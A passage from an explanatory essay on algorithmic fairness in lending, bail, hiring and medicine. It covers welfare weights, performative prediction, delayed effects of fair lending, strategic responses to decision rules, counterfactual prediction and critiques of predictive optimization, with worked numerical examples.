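| Actual | 64% and 60% | 53.0 and 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect | 100% and 100% | 65.9 and 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality between and within racial groups increases from one scenario to the next. The spread does increase each time, and it more than doubles under perfect prediction. But the racial gap grows only when the race adjustment ends, and perfect prediction then narrows it slightly. The adjustment has the same effect as a group-specific threshold, so it would be acceptable under the 2018 thesis.

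Some of the extra spread is also easy to defend, because 36% of Black defendants with high actual scores did not reoffend, and under perfect prediction none of them would get a high score. The estimates are rough because they assume that a defendant's score is as good as random given race, age, sex, criminal record and charge, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

### Who chooses the goal?

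A planner who dislikes inequality can include it in what she maximizes. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, describes welfare functions that apply a curve v to each person's welfare Y and average the results:

social welfare = E[v(Y)].

If v flattens as Y rises, gains count for more when they go to people who have less. Suppose v is the square root and a job adds $21,000 to someone's income. In thousands of dollars, the job raises v from √4 = 2 to √25 = 5 for a person with an income of 4, but only from √100 = 10 to √121 = 11 for a person with an income of 100. The planner would therefore give the first person three times the weight of the second, and she could apply that weight after making her predictions, like any other welfare weight. If such a planner ran the firm in the first table, she could learn exactly who was productive and still hire everybody.

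The 2021 paper *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* treats the decision-maker's objective and the measure of inequality as the same thing, so the conflict that Kasy and Abebe describe disappears.

A profit-seeking firm has no reason to adopt such an objective. Kasy imagines a company that promotes the employees who will contribute most to profits. Its algorithm passes over a woman because it predicts she will have children, and a man because it predicts he will care for elderly relatives. An economist in the example finds no discrimination, since the algorithm maximizes profits as intended. Kasy also proves that when a firm earns nearly as much as it would with perfect information, predictive parity and equalized odds approximately hold, because few errors of any kind remain. The firm can satisfy both criteria while hiring far more people from one group than from the other.

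Kasy and Abebe ask who gets to choose an algorithm's objective. They suggest working backwards from decisions to the welfare weights that would justify them. Suppose a treatment costs $1,000, and a hospital gives it to a patient who would gain $500 worth of health but refuses it to one who would gain $2,000. The first decision makes sense only if the hospital counts the first patient's gains at least double, and the second only if it counts the other patient's gains at half or less. Its decisions therefore weight the first patient's gains at least four times as heavily as the second's, whatever its stated policy.

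*Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) argues that a social planner should set the weights and designers should build them into the training objective. In one of its examples, a school predicts which students would pass an exam with extra help, but not how much each would benefit from passing. Under the 2018 thesis, the school would predict both and apply its weights afterwards. Either approach needs a planner with authority over the people who build and use the system.

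### Predictions that change the outcome

Predictions can affect a person's chance of success or repayment, which we have so far treated as a fact to be estimated. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general framework for such cases, in which the data depend partly on the model in use.

Suppose a customer would default with a probability of 6% at a lender's basic interest rate. The lender charges more to people it considers risky, and higher payments make default more likely. If it predicts a risk of p, the actual risk becomes

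6% + 0.4p.

A prediction of 6% raises the actual risk to 8.4%. If the lender retrains on the new data, it predicts 8.4% and the risk rises to 9.4%. The process settles at 10%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Researchers call such a predictor *performatively stable*, because retraining on the data it produces doesn't change it. The lender couldn't tell from those data that the customer's risk was only 6% at the basic rate.

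Accuracy becomes ambiguous when predictions affect outcomes. If a lender predicts a 10% chance of default for each customer and 10% default, it is right on average and its mean squared error is 0.09. If it instead predicts 0%, customers pay the basic rate and only 6% default. That prediction is wrong, but its mean squared error is lower, at 0.06, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that influence outcomes and still pass tests of accuracy on the outcomes they produce. Passing these tests doesn't ensure that a predictor benefits the people it affects. The customer charged for a 10% risk would have been better off under the less accurate prediction.

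### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

A lender's decisions can also change the people it later makes predictions about. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) simulate loans where repayment raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. In one of their scenarios, a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so the bank expects to profit only from borrowers whose chance of repayment is above 80%. The table assumes a profit of $100 and a loss of $400.

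| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit | Expected change in credit score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $50 | +52.5 |
| 75% | −$25 | +18.75 |
| 60% | −$100 | −15 |
| 40% | −$200 | −60 |

A bank that wants only profit would lend just to people in the first row, and a planner who wanted to raise credit scores would also lend to those in the second. If a fairness criterion made the bank lend to people in all four rows, and each row had the same number of people, their average credit score would fall by about a point.

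Demographic parity is most likely to have this effect when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less by lending to more of that group than by turning away good customers from the larger one. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, with Black borrowers making up 18% of the population. Demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity did not. When a default cost the bank ten times the profit on a good loan, neither criterion lowered the average, because the bank started from a much higher threshold.

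Liu and colleagues suggest setting the group's threshold to raise its average score as much as possible while limiting the bank's lost profit. In the table, that means lowering the threshold from 80% toward 67%. The predicted chance of repayment stays the same, as the 2018 thesis recommends, but the bank also has to predict how a loan affects the borrower. A credit score is a narrow measure of that effect because it leaves out whatever the borrower bought with the money. The simulation also assumes that a refusal does no harm.

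In some conditions, lending to more of the disadvantaged group also benefits the bank. Suppose an applicant has a 79% chance of repaying, so the bank expects to lose $5 on a first loan. If she repays, her chance rises to 86%, and a second loan is worth $30 to the bank. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time. Over both rounds the bank expects to gain 0.79 × $30 − $5, or about $19, compared with nothing if it refuses her at the start.

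Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice if two conditions hold. Fairness must mean helping the worse-off group without raising anyone's threshold, and borrowers at the bank's break-even point must become better customers after getting a loan. Some larger weight then does at least as well for both fairness and the bank once borrowers return, and better for one of them. If fairness instead means closing the gap between groups, the bank may also refuse good customers from the better-off group, and that loss can outweigh the gain.

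Their analysis also shows that a lender that measures success by how few wrong decisions it makes, rather than by profit, can gain when borrowers default. Defaulting pushes borrowers' scores well below the threshold, which harms them but makes them easier to classify next time, so the lender's accuracy improves.

### When people respond to the rule

People may also change their behavior because they know how an algorithm will treat them. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) call this *algorithmic endogeneity*.

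Suppose a job is worth $10,000 to an applicant, and training for it costs $4,000. Trained applicants pass a test 80% of the time and untrained ones 20%. If an employer hires everyone who passes, training raises an applicant's chance of a job by 60 percentage points, which is worth $6,000, so people train. Now suppose the employer expects nobody in group B to train. It will treat a pass from B as luck and hire nobody from the group. Training is then worthless to members of B, so they don't train, and the employer's prediction comes true. The two groups are equally able, but a perfectly calibrated predictor that uses group membership helps to maintain the gap in training and hiring between them.

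Equalized odds has an advantage here that it lacked when behavior was fixed. A person's incentive to train depends on the difference between a trained and an untrained applicant's chance of getting the job. Equalized odds makes each of these chances the same across groups, so, as Patty and Penn point out, the incentive is the same too. They cite work by Jung and colleagues in which, for the same reason, the rule that best deters crime typically has equal error rates across groups. A planner could still equalize the odds through the decision rule, without altering the predictor.

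Hiding group membership is a harder case for the 2018 thesis. The planner wanted a group-aware predictor because she could always ignore the group. But applicants must believe that she will ignore it, and an employer who has the information and profits from using it cannot easily convince them. With a group-blind predictor, members of B would get the same reward for passing the test as members of A, and so would have the same reason to train.

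Blinding does not always help, though. In related work on hiring, Patty and Penn find that it can benefit both applicants and employers, harm both, or help one at the other's expense. Several patterns of behavior may be self-sustaining, and the effect of blinding depends on which pattern people follow.

### Predicting the result of each decision

The trouble often comes from predicting one outcome when the decision-maker needs predictions of at least two. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin) discusses a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the model to send low-risk patients home would have denied asthma patients the care that kept them alive.

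The following numbers are invented:

| | Risk of death if admitted | Risk of death if sent home | Share admitted in the past | Ordinary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 20% | 90% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 8% | 10% | 50% | 9% |

The ordinary prediction is the average of the first two columns, weighted by how doctors treated such patients in the past. It is accurate as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. If a hospital with room for only half the patients used this prediction to decide whom to admit, it would choose those without asthma and save 2 lives per 100 admitted, while admitting those with asthma would save 15.

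Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to each person under every available decision. Statisticians call these results *potential outcomes*, and call the ones for decisions that aren't made *counterfactual outcomes*. The lender in the earlier example would estimate a 6% risk at the basic rate and 10% at the higher one, and could see that its own pricing caused the difference.

This changes where prediction ends and decision begins, but the two remain separate. The predictor f(x, g) becomes f(x, g, d), so the modeler has to know which decisions are possible, but not how anyone values the results. Two planners with different welfare weights can use the same predictions. Zezulka and Genin therefore think such predictions should be judged mainly by their accuracy.

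They also object to adjusting predictions to produce good results. If modelers exaggerate some people's risk so that caseworkers will help them, the caseworkers will stop trusting the scores once they notice. Officials who disagree about whom to help also need predictions that have not been adjusted to favor one answer. In Swiss data on job training, Zezulka and Genin found that officials had tended to keep high-risk workers out of the most effective programs, although those workers stood to gain the most. Giving them priority would have narrowed the gender gap in employment without raising long-term unemployment overall. People who wanted to help the neediest and people who wanted to spend money efficiently could therefore have agreed, but they could not have learned this from ordinary risk scores.

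Counterfactual predictions are harder to make. If hospitals had admitted every patient with asthma, their records would contain nothing about what happens to such patients at home. Zezulka and Genin also assume that announcing a prediction does not change the effect of a decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, doctors became complacent about a patient because the prediction was good.

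The line between prediction and decision is harder to maintain when people respond to the whole hiring rule. The employer would need to predict how many members of group B would train under each rule it might adopt, including untried ones. If planners with different values had those predictions, they could share them too. In practice, somebody has to decide which rules to test, and a planner who cares more about group B will want to test different ones.

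### An accurate forecast of an unjust world

A prediction can carry past injustice forward even if nobody's behavior affects it. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argued in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that this problem is inherent in prediction. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, any forecast of arrests based on that past will rate them as higher risk on average, whether an algorithm or a judge makes it.

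Mayson doubts the usual remedies for racial disparities in risk assessment. Hiding race can make forecasts worse for Black defendants, and adjusting scores until the groups look alike conceals real differences in risk. Judges who work without an algorithm base their predictions on the same past, and their reasoning is harder to inspect. Mayson wants courts to predict something else where arrests are a poor measure of crime, and to shift their response from detention toward support where the difference in risk is real.

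Suppose 100 defendants each have a 40% chance of missing their court date. If the court detains them all, everyone appears, but 60 people go to jail who would have come anyway. If the court instead offers reminders and free transport that halve the risk, 20 people miss court and nobody goes to jail. The predictor is the same in both cases, but in the second a high score brings help, so a group with higher average scores gets more help.

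Mayson's proposal fits the 2018 thesis well and goes beyond it, because the planner changes both what the court can do to people and the threshold for doing it. The court should also predict the effect of support as well as the risk, because the people most likely to miss court may not be those who would come if offered a ride. For a defendant who is likely to commit serious violence, support may not reduce the risk enough to replace detention.

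### Should the decision rest on a prediction at all?

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) are more skeptical. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, they examine systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions based on those predictions. They raise seven objections and find that these apply across eight consequential applications. A good prediction may not show which intervention works, and the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters. The people in the data may differ from those the system will judge, and those being judged may game the system. Its accuracy may also differ between groups in ways that no adjustment to the algorithm can fix. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the savings expected from automation.

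Zezulka and Genin's remaining objection is that many social outcomes cannot be predicted well. They cite the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict outcomes such as school grades from a large, high-quality survey. None of the 160 approaches was very accurate, and all of them made mistakes about the same families.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that we can often learn little about what happens to people from an algorithm's statistical properties. He would examine the organization that uses the algorithm and the politics around it.

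Mayson and the critics of predictive optimization agree that changing the scores will not repair an unjust system, but they disagree about whether the scores are worth having. Mayson's defense of them is persuasive when the alternative is a judge's own guess about the future, which has most of the same faults. It is weaker when an institution could avoid forecasting, as a court could by releasing everyone charged with a minor offense, or a school could by offering tutoring to every pupil.

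The 2018 theorem cannot settle this disagreement, because it compares predictors and assumes that one will be used. Suppose the best available predictor can only sort defendants into two groups, one with a 25% risk of missing court and one with a 35% risk. No planner could rank the defendants better, but if the court detains the higher-risk group, 65 of every 100 people it jails would have appeared. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues would ask the court to justify jailing those 65 before anyone tries to improve the score.
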